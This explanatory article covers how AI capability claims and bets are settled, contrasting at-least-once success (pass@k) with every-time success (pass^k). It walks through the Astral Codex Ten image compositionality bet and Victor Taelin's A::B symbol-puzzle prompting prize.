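# Doing a task once and doing it reliably: why AI capability challenges are hard to settle

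## What a single success shows and what "reliably" adds

People who disagree about what artificial intelligence can do sometimes bet on whether a program will pass a milestone by a certain date. Sponsors offer prizes for the first system to solve a puzzle, and researchers publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for grading the answers. Every such challenge needs a success condition, a written rule for deciding whether a system has met it. Most of these systems are language models, which produce text or computer code piece by piece, or agents, which are language models that use software tools such as a web browser or a company's database. They often complete a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. If the success condition doesn't account for this, both sides of a bet can be convinced that they have won.

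Suppose a tester asks a model to total forty expense receipts. The tester runs the model 1,000 times on the same receipts, and it returns the correct total 700 times. Each run is a trial, which is one attempt by a system at one task, from a fresh start with no memory of earlier attempts, that the tester grades as a success or a failure. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed, over a stated set of tasks and under stated conditions. Here it is 70%, for one task and one set of conditions.

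Someone who says that the model can total these receipts is right, since it has done so 700 times. But it is also true that the model cannot do so reliably, because an accountant who used it once a month would get a wrong total three or four times a year. Another thousand trials would not bring people who make these two claims closer to agreement, because both already accept the 70% success rate and differ over what "can" requires. If each had watched only one trial, there would be a 42% chance that one saw a success and the other a failure, and then they might well be arguing about the facts too.

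*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it on some occasion). Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. A bettor who writes "can" into the terms of a bet also relies on such a theory, often without stating it.

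### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes how probable every candidate is. The software around it then draws one candidate at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This random draw is called sampling. If one receipt has a smudged digit that is probably a 7 and possibly a 1, the software will draw the 1 in some trials, and the rest of the sum will build on the wrong figure.

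A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one, so the same request should get the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

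He traces the differences to how busy the server is. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. With calculation routines whose results do not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

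Repeatable answers can still be wrong. A model that misreads the smudged digit the same way every time is no use to the accountant. Testing a fully deterministic system ten times on the same input also gives no more information than testing it once.

Agents also face variation in their surroundings. A website changes its layout, a tool times out, or a customer words the same request differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such changes separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, then again with reworded instructions, deliberate tool faults, and changes to the data format. Most models coped well with the faults and format changes, but some remained sensitive to rewording as slight as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on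 consistency, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of going about a task.

A success rate therefore measures performance under the conditions of the test. If the tester used a single wording of the request, the 70% applies to that wording, and the accountant's own wording may produce a higher or lower rate.

### At least once and every time

Two measures separate the readings of "can". Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials at the same task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k trials at the same task succeed. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

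pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For the receipts, p is 0.7. Over ten trials, the chance that the model finds the right total at least once (pass@k) is 1 − 0.3^10, or above 99.99%, and the chance that it finds the right total every time (pass^k) is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

| Success rate per trial | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | below 0.001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 70% | above 99.99% | 2.8% |
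| 90% | above 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | above 99.99% | 90% |

For systems with per-trial success rates between 50% and 99%, pass@10 (the chance of at least one success in ten trials) is always close to 100%, while pass^10 (the chance that all ten succeed) ranges from about 0.1% to 90%. A system needs a success rate of about 93% per trial to have an even chance of succeeding in all ten.

Pass@k comes from code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python programs. They wrote 164 programming problems, each with unit tests, which are short checks that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt at each. It solved 77.5% with 100 attempts per problem, using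 the unit tests to pick out any that worked. Another version had only a 0.5% chance per attempt of solving one of the sample problems, but 100 attempts would still produce a working program about 39% of the time.

The unit tests did most of the work in that gain. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to letting an oracle, which knows the tests in advance, choose the best of k attempts. When they took the oracle away and kept whichever of the 100 attempts the model itself had rated most probable, the share of solved problems dropped to 44.5%. A programmer with good tests can throw away ninety-nine bad programs at little cost. The accountant has no independent total to check against, and so cannot tell which seven of ten answers are right. (Taking the most common answer would help. If each run is right 70% of the time, a majority of eleven runs is right about 92% of the time. But then the system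 on trial is eleven runs plus a vote, and two bettors would have to agree on whether that counts as one attempt.)

When an agent acts on the world, a later success may not repair an earlier failure. For example, issuing a refund correctly on the second try doesn't recover the money sent to the wrong customer on the first. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the pass^k metric for this kind of work in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

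A tester does not know p and has to estimate both measures from n trials, of which c succeeded. Yao and colleagues give the estimators for a single task, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n:

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k)

estimate of pass^k = C(c,k)/C(n,k)

Pass@k and pass^k can both be estimated by looking at every possible group of k trials out of the n that the tester ran. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share with only successes. Say the model totals the receipts correctly in 7 of 10 trials, and k is 3. There are 120 groups of three. Only one consists entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%.

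Substituting c/n for p and computing 0.7^3, which gives 34.3%, is simpler but biased. The observed share of successes is sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it, and raising it to a power gives the high readings more weight, so on average the result overstates pass^k. The same shortcut understates pass@k on average. The estimators above are unbiased, though for a single task they can be very coarse. If k equals n, for example, the estimate of pass^k is 1 when every trial succeeds and 0 otherwise.

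Benchmarks therefore average over many tasks. The tester has to compute pass^k for each task before averaging, because a success rate averaged over tasks hides how the failures are spread. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. A 66.5% chance of success on every task would have given a pass^20 of about 0.03%. The actual figure is much higher because the model completed nearly half of the tasks on all 20 trials and did poorly on much of the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, had an average success rate of 51.70%. It succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but every time on only 10.93%, so its results varied between trials on more than three quarters of them.

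The same percentage can thus describe quite different systems. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. Its pass rate can drop from 90% to 60% because it can no longer do some tasks at all, or because it still solves nine of the ten tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four. A user who knows which tasks always fail can give those to someone else, but has to check all the work if failures are scattered at random over nearly every task.

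Researchers disagree on how to measure capability and reliability. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses pass@3 to measure capability and pass^3 to measure reliability, and finds that scores fall two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also treats success on every run as reliability, but measures capability by the plain success rate. Rabanser and colleagues want a measure of reliability that does not rise simply because a system gets better at the task. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the success rate on a task, averaged over tasks. It is 0 for a task that the system completes half the time, and 1 for a task that it always completes or always fails. The receipts model would score 0.16, and a model that never found the right total would score 1. This kind of consistency is sensible to measure,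 but few people who write "reliably" into a bet have it in mind.

### What it takes to settle a claim

An existence claim is a claim that a system has done something at least once, so one verified success settles it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a success conclusive, since it sets a lower bound on what the system can do. Failures are much weaker evidence, because someone else may find a better way to run the same model. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of security flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, put better software around the same model, and it then exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Existence claims are therefore easier to prove than to disprove,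 and a bet on one needs a deadline, or the sceptic can never collect.

The success has to be verified because a model can get a right answer by luck or with human help. Random guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so one correct answer to such a question is almost no evidence of ability. The total of forty receipts is practically impossible to guess to the cent, so one correct total is strong evidence that the model can do the sum, provided that no person helped.

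A rate claim is a claim that a system succeeds at least a stated share of the time, and supporting it takes many trials. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, warns against inferring how often a system succeeds from a demonstration that it can. One success in one planned trial rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. That bound doesn't hold if somebody ran the system an unknown number of times and showed the best result. Seven successes in ten trials fit any true rate from about 35% to 93%, and 70 in a hundred fit any from about 60% to 79%. The claim must also name the tasks and the conditions, since a system may do well on one set of receipts and badly on the next.

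A never claim is a claim that a system does a task without ever doing some forbidden thing. One failure refutes it, and no finite number of clean trials proves it. Clean trials can still limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the largest failure rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of a clean record, which is close to 3/n for large n.

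In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, to use the rule of three. They recommended it for samples larger than 30, but even at 20 it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%. None of the published series they looked at included an injury to a major blood vessel that killed the patient or led to the loss of a limb. Using the rule, they calculated that these results were still compatible with such an injury in as many as 4 of every 1,000 operations in one series and 12 of every 100 in another.

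Ten trials without a failure still leave room for a failure rate of up to 26%, which is not far from the receipts model's 30%. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. A hundred runs on a single stack of receipts would be weak evidence of how the model would handle next month's stack.

One way to test a claim that a system never fails is to restate it as a very high success rate, though people disagree about how high. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, think that agents working alone where the stakes are high need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before it stops mattering how they fail, but they allow that others might accept 99%. Supporting even the 99.9% figure would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

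### The words that cause trouble

A qualifier is a word or phrase that narrows a success condition, and it often determines which kind of claim the parties have made. "Reliably" implies a success rate without specifying it. "Arbitrary" widens the set of tasks without specifying who picks them or how strange they may be. If taken literally, "without an intervention", "without inventing anything" and "bug-free" mean that the system never fails in that way, but they leave open how long it must go without a failure and how small a lapse would count as one. "Without human help" is less strict than it sounds until someone decides whether a person may reword the request, or run the system ten times and keep the best answer.

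## The 2022 bet on drawing five pictures correctly

DALL-E 2, an image model that OpenAI released in 2022, drew pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. It usually drew the right objects but often combined them incorrectly. When a user asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside them, it drew spheres, cubes and plenty of red, but gave shapes the wrong colours and positions. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine described parts into a correct whole.

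Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors within months. A commenter named Vitor thought truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet on it. Alexander accepted, partly because he had seen similar errors disappear. In his post *My Bet*, he took nine prompts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had shown the language model GPT-2 failing on, and gave them to a newer version of its successor, GPT-3. It got between five and seven right.

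Alexander later set out the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, he and Vitor would give the best available image model five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
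- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball, drawn as pixel art

The model would draw ten images for each prompt, as DALL-E 2 did. Alexander would win $100 if, on three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

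For each prompt, only one of the ten images had to be correct "in every particular"; the other nine could be wrong in any way. Each prompt therefore tested whether the model could succeed at least once in ten tries, the kind of success that pass@10 measures.

### How graders scored the pictures

DALL-E 2 scored 0/5 in June 2022. The astronauts, foxes and lipstick were mostly there, but the lipstick tended to be on the astronaut instead of the fox. One picture showed a farmer in front of a cathedral, and Alexander didn't count it because the prompt said "in".

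Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had persuaded Google to run the prompts on its unreleased model Imagen, and he gave it 3/5, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced all the humans with robots. He wrote that the robot with the basketball was "sort of an attempt" at a farmer, since it had a little hat. Another Google model, PARTI, passed two prompts and got a third right on the eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed.

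Many readers thought Alexander was being generous to himself. Surge AI, a company that employs people to label and grade data for AI developers, asked ten of its raters to judge each picture. Nine of them accepted one of the cat pictures. They split five to five on the best llama picture. Some thought the round object at the llama's rear was a globe, some couldn't tell whether it hung from the llama or from the robot's hand, and some thought the rider looked like a teenager. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Only the cat passed, for a score of 1/5, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

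Surge also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures. They said the llama's bell was around its neck or on its snout. They said the robot and the cat were on a stage or in front of a striped backdrop, and none mentioned a factory. But when raters knew the prompt, majorities accepted three of the cat pictures. Knowing the prompt makes a grader more likely to see a factory, so Surge could have justified a score of 0/5 by grading only on the guesses.

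Surge AI's Edwin Chen (2024) reported a second round that January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Five raters graded ten images per prompt from each of two newer models. Midjourney got none of its fifty images right. DALL-E 3 scored 2/5, producing correct images for two of the five prompts. By Surge AI's count, nine of its ten cat pictures were right, as were two of its ten farmer pictures and none of the other thirty. The bell was never near the llama's tail. Two of the fox pictures came close. In one, the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without seeing the prompt mistook the lipstick for a tongue or a cherry.

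This upset people who had been forecasting the result. Alexander recalls that users of prediction markets had given him a 62% chance of a win that year. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%. One market commenter called Chen "an asshole". The Metaculus question was whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters who correctly predicted how good the models would become could still lose if they misjudged how strictly Chen would read words like "holding".

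Graders kept disagreeing as the models improved. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a December 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gave Google's newer model 4/5, using at most four images per prompt. Alexander gave it 3/5 because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Either score would have been enough to win the bet, but Chen didn't reply to Alexander's request for a ruling, and Alexander decided to let the bet run to its end date.

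On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander judged all five pictures correct, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. He was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which makes red objects look more orange.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten still complained about the pictures. One thought the ball was obviously orange, the normal colour of a basketball. Another objected that the dark lines in the stained glass, which stand for the metal strips between the panes, often didn't join up. A third thought the factory looked more like an old boiler room. But the reader who disliked the glass would still have given 4/5, and the one who disliked the factory agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander had two prompts to spare, so the bet could be settled without deciding whether the ball was red.

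Vitor conceded, but complained in the same comments that he had never agreed to the robots and that Alexander had announced the 2022 victory without asking him. Alexander admitted this and apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*. Vitor also thought that his prompts had been "a bit too easy" and that he would have won with a two-year deadline. The scores support his claim about the deadline, since the best score that Surge had accepted by early 2024 was 2/5.

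### What the terms required

Suppose that a model gets each image right 7% of the time, whatever the prompt. The chance that all ten images for a prompt are wrong is 0.93^10, or 48%, so the model passes the prompt 52% of the time. If q is its chance of passing one prompt, its chance of passing at least three of the five is

P(win) = 10q^3(1 − q)^2 + 5q^4(1 − q) + q^5

which is about 53% here. A model that drew the scene wrong thirteen times out of fourteen would have been a slight favourite to win the bet. One of Alexander's readers made the same point more simply: he needed three good images out of fifty, a hit rate of 6%.

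The next table compares this rule with two others that Alexander and Vitor could have chosen. It gives the chance of passing three of the five prompts if a pass requires one, six, or all ten images to be correct.

| Share of images right | One of ten needed | Six of ten needed | All ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 53% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 20% | 99% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
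| 50% | above 99.9% | 28% | below 0.001% |
| 80% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 1% |
| 95% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 68% |

Under the bet's actual rule, which requires only one of ten images to be right, a model needs to get about 7% of its images right for an even chance of winning. It would need about 55% if six of the ten had to be right, and 93% if all ten did. The actual rule suits an illustrator, who can look at ten pictures and throw nine away, much better than it would suit a company that prints whatever the model produces.

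The five prompts weren't equally hard, so the table's assumption of equal difficulty doesn't hold. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. A model with a 22% chance on every image would have met the bet's terms more than 99% of the time. DALL-E 3 fell short because nine of its eleven correct images were of cats in top hats. Requiring success on three different prompts gave Vitor some protection against a model that could draw only one kind of picture. Under the all-ten rule, DALL-E 3 would have scored 0/5, because one of its ten cat images was missing the hat.

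GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. If the five prompts were about equally hard for it, five correct first tries rule out, at 95% confidence, any success rate below 55%. That lower limit is far above 7%, but a model that succeeds 55% of the time would still almost never get ten pictures right in a row.

### One set of prompts or a general ability

Gary Marcus replied within a day in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but objected to the opening of Alexander's post, which described it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". (Alexander had been more careful in 2022, when he expressly did not claim that Imagen had fully mastered it.) Marcus called the description a motte and bailey, in which someone proves a modest claim and then takes credit for a much bolder one. He argued that success on some compositional prompts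 does not show success on compositional prompts in general.

One of Marcus's reasons was contamination, which happens when test items end up in a model's training data. The five prompts had been public for three years. A developer could have trained on them by accident, or had contractors produce pictures to fix this well-known failure. He therefore thought it was a mistake to draw any conclusion from prompts published years earlier.

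He also tried his own prompts. In one, he asked GPT-4o to draw five characters lined up on a stage in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when he asked it to find the errors. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour.

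Under the bet's rules, four failures would not have been enough to fail the prompt. A model that gets this picture right 7% of the time will fail on its first four tries about 75% of the time, but will still produce at least one correct picture in ten tries slightly more often than not. Marcus, however, was concerned with reliability over arbitrary prompts, not with whether GPT-4o could ever draw this scene. Two weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, he had complained that "you can't count on the system to correctly interpret any given prompt", while allowing that people could often get what they wanted by rewording their requests. Four failures support that complaint only for prompts about as odd as his, and five correct pictures do little to answer it.

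The contamination argument is weaker. In his open thread, Alexander answered that anyone could check that GPT-4o did as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. One of his readers had proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the picture "soundly convincing". Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, a prompt very close in form to those in the bet. If the model had only memorised five answers, it should have done badly on these prompts. Its success doesn't rule out heavy training on that type of prompt, but it shows that the model learned something more general than the five answers.

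(Alexander also argued in the comments that nobody except an AI had ever made images for the bet, so there was nothing to learn from. This is not quite right. In 2022 Surge had its raters draw robot farmers with red basketballs and published a few of the results. It is hard to believe that a handful of amateur drawings made the difference.)

Alexander had reported a failure too. He asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. The fox was to have a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o drew the raven on a sort of extra shoulder, almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. Alexander compared the model to a person who hears a long request once and tries to hold it all in working memory. He expected the problem to go away once models could plan, draw one part of a picture, check it against the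 prompt and then draw the next. He thought that models move from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that "real understanding" is what people call patterns as deep as their own. On this view, the gap between people and AI is large but is a difference of degree.

Some arithmetic supports him. If a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get every detail right in 77% of pictures with five details and 36% of pictures with twenty. So a model can fail on long prompts even if it handles each detail as well as it does in short ones. Alexander wrote that a smart human can complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt, but several readers doubted it, and one said he would get lost after a few objects.

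But some very short prompts also fail. NYU's *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) includes a request for a violin with strings but no bridge. In November 2024, ChatGPT drew the bridge all three times. The prompt has almost no details to keep track of, but it is difficult because nearly every violin in the model's training data had a bridge, just as nearly every basketball was orange. By July 2025, ChatGPT could leave the bridge out.

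### Image models in late 2026

No one seems to have published a rerun of Marcus's five-character prompt on a 2026 model, but people have kept trying similar prompts. Will Keleher asks every new image model for a spider without its left front leg. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, he reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 came closest but removed the wrong leg. Google's model drew all eight legs, though it detected its error, which GPT-4o could not do with Marcus's pictures. Image models also still make mistakes when labelling the parts of a diagram, another of Marcus's tests. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) discusses a mislabelled map from August whose watermark indicated that it was made with OpenAI's tools.

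Results on larger tests vary widely with the prompts and the scoring. Recent models score about 90% on GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that checks simple features such as colours, positions and small numbers of objects. Even on these simple checks, the automatic grader can be wrong. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked images that GenEval's grader had failed and judged some of them correct.

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, took descriptions of about 7,000 real photographs, picked the 48 that looked hardest to draw, and gave images partial credit for each requirement met. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and lost points mainly for miscounted objects and distorted shapes. One prompt asked for a car-shaped mailbox. FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, drew a mailbox on wheels that didn't look like a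 car, but it scored 50 because the colour, the tyres and the address were right. That image would have received no credit under the terms of Alexander and Vitor's bet.

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) did the opposite in *GenOlympiad*, writing 801 prompts that they expected the best models to fail. One is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. For prompts like these, a program marks the relevant objects and then counts or measures them, which avoids disputes such as whether a llama's bell is a globe. The strict score is the share of pictures that meet every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro, which scored 84.8 on the photograph descriptions, had the best strict score of any image model, at 23.9%. GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's developer version of the image generator that won Alexander his bet, scored 5.2%.

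These results fit Marcus's argument in one respect, because a model can pass all five of the bet's prompts and still fail nearly all of a harder set. They also show steady improvement. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9%, almost three times GPT-Image-1's score. When Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it, the score rose to 33.0%. The gain was largest on prompts like the one with the dice, where the language model could work out the numbers in advance. The strict score fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial and 3D prompts. GPT-6 Astra, which drew by writing code for a web page, scored 40.5%, but its pictures were less attractive.

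Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that making image models bigger will not alone give them compositionality. They say that the training data contain almost no explicit negations, such as a bicycle without wheels, and that the models' continuous calculations are poorly suited to yes-or-no logic. The scores in *GenOlympiad* give this some support, because rewriting the prompt or drawing with code helped far more than OpenAI's last model upgrade did. But Alexander had predicted in 2025 that models would need to plan their pictures, and working out the dice before drawing them is a simple form of planning. Marcus predicted that easy counterexamples would still be around at the end of 2027. With a year to go, he looks likely to be right, even if each new model gets some of his old ones right.

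## The A::B puzzle prize and its 90% pass mark

Alexander needed only one correct picture in ten to pass a prompt. In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered $10,000 for a prompt that would get a language model to solve a small symbol puzzle at least 90% of the time. This was a much stricter condition, and a program could grade the answers. Someone won within days, but people still argued over which puzzle he had meant.

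### How the puzzle works

Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, defined a system called A::B with four tokens: A#, #A, B# and #B. (A token here is a symbol in the puzzle, not a piece of text as in a language model.) A puzzle is a row of these tokens. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the solver has to rewrite them:

- A# #A disappears
- B# #B disappears
- A# #B becomes #B A#
- B# #A becomes #A B#

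In other words, facing tokens cancel if their letters match and swap places if they don't. The solver continues until no # signs face each other. Taelin's original post ended with a seven-token puzzle, which takes seven steps:

| Step | Rewrite | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A# B# B# #A B# #A #B |
| 1 | third and fourth tokens swap | A# B# #A B# B# #A #B |
| 2 | second and third swap | A# #A B# B# B# #A #B |
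| 3 | first two cancel | B# B# B# #A #B |
| 4 | third and fourth swap | B# B# #A B# #B |
| 5 | last two cancel | B# B# #A |
| 6 | last two swap | B# #A B# |
| 7 | first two swap | #A B# B# |

A solver who starts with a different facing pair gets the same answer in the same number of steps. Each step is easy, but a single mistake makes everything after it wrong.

The number of steps varies a lot between puzzles of the same length. A random 12-token puzzle takes about 6 steps on average. The worst case, six A# tokens followed by six #B tokens, takes 36 because each A# has to swap with each #B.

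### The claim and the terms of the prize

Taelin announced the puzzle on Twitter as one that "GPTs will NEVER solve". He used "GPTs" to mean language models built on the transformer, a 2017 neural network design that most language models use. He wrote that most children could learn and solve the puzzle in a minute while every existing AI failed, and he took this as proof that GPTs could not reason at all outside their training data. The post is preserved in a prediction market, *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*.

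Taelin set out the prize's terms later, in *A::B Prompting Challenge*. An entry was a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, which the model would read before each puzzle. The prompt could contain anything, including worked examples and code. The model then had a single inference call, meaning one uninterrupted answer, of up to 32,000 tokens. It could work step by step and check itself, but it had to end by writing out the solution.

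Entrants could use any transformer model that was already public, but they could not train it on the puzzle. The model could not search the internet or run code, since a short program can solve A::B. An answer that hit the model's length limit before reaching a solution counted as a miss.

Entries closed on 10 April. To stop people copying each other, Taelin had entrants first post a hash of their prompt, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but it would no longer match if the entrant changed a word. The earliest hash that matched a valid prompt would win. To be valid, a prompt had to get the model to solve at least 45 of 50 random 12-token puzzles. This pass mark is a decision rule, the number of successes out of a fixed number of trials at which a claim is accepted.

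According to the newsletter item *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, the best models solved about 10% of the puzzles at first, but entrants passed 90% within 48 hours. The winner went by Bob, or futuristfrog. Taelin, who had subtitled the challenge "$10k to prove me wrong!", announced that somebody had beaten it.

The models were the same as two days earlier, and only the prompts had changed. The notation was part of the difficulty. When one commenter on the prediction market replaced the four tokens with the letters A to D and added some instructions, GPT-4 made only one mistake on the seven-token puzzle. At least one entry for the prize also replaced the tokens. On 7 April, VladimirReshetnikov (2024) published on GitHub an explanation that Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, had generated after failing at A::B several times. The suggested remedies were more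 worked examples and, for a robust solution, possibly a different architecture. Within the week, Claude 3 Opus was solving the puzzles with a better prompt. As with GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows, the early failures were poor evidence of what the model could do, because they came from only one setup.

### Seven tokens or twelve

Some readers had taken the seven-token puzzle as the challenge, and accused Taelin of moving the goalposts when the prize required twelve. They had good reason, because the instruction in the post was to "just show them this prompt", and the prompt contained one particular puzzle. On that reading, a single correct answer refutes the "never solve" claim.

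Taelin replied that the seven tokens were only an example and that he had meant the A::B problem as a whole. He apologised for the confusion and replaced the example in the published prompt with a blank. He also admitted that his original statement was "absolutely wrong", since GPTs could obviously solve seven-token puzzles. He argued for longer puzzles because there are only about 16,000 seven-token ones, so somebody could list every solution in a prompt. That list would exceed his own limit of 8,000 text tokens, but a model could certainly memorise the solutions. There are nearly 17 million twelve-token puzzles.

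The word "puzzle" allows both readings, since it can mean one crossword or crosswords in general. The readers were right about the text of the post, and Taelin more or less conceded this. But his complaint was that models cannot apply unfamiliar rules, and one correct seven-token answer is weak evidence against that. The 12-token challenge tested this better. He published the new terms before he judged any entries, and accepted the result when an entry met them.

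The charge is stronger against his claims about longer puzzles. In the same document he predicted that no GPT would ever solve 20-token puzzles without running code. He also wrote that a win at 12 tokens would not mean GPTs could solve the problem in general, and that he had chosen that length partly to make a win possible. He said this before anybody had won, so it wasn't an excuse made up afterwards. But he gave no success rate for the 20-token prediction and didn't specify what length would count as "in general", so someone who doubts that models can solve A::B in general can answer every success by asking for a longer puzzle.

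Traders in the prediction market gave GPT-5 a 79% chance of solving puzzles of at least 20 tokens with "good consistency", as judged by the market's creator. The model would get only Taelin's original description, with its one worked example. Commenters noticed that this also made the task harder, because the prompt that won the $10,000 was long and carefully engineered; one called it "comically long". People who count the prompt as part of the system will say that a model with a good prompt solved A::B in 2024, but those who want the model to learn the rules from a plain description, as Taelin thought a child could, will see that as a separate question.

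Taelin also claimed that an average child could learn the puzzle, and that a dedicated adult could do the 100 steps of the hardest 20-token puzzle with close to 100% success. He didn't test either claim. His evidence was that human calculators in the Mathematical Tables Project, an American programme that employed people to compute tables by hand, had multiplied 20-digit numbers with over 99% success. This is fair evidence about trained workers with a procedure and a checker, which is roughly what the winning prompt gave the model, but it is weaker evidence about children.

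### What 45 out of 50 can tell apart

The challenge asked for a success rate of at least 90%, but Taelin could only observe 50 trials. If a prompt's true success rate is p, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(50,i) p^i (1 − p)^(50−i), summed from i = 45 to i = 50

The table gives this chance for several values of p. It also covers a version of the test with ten times as many trials and the rule Taelin used for a second prize, which required at least 10 of 12.

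| True success rate | 10 of 12 | 45 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 80% | 56% | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 85% | 74% | 22% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 89% | 62% | 54% |
| 95% | 98% | 96% | above 99.9% |

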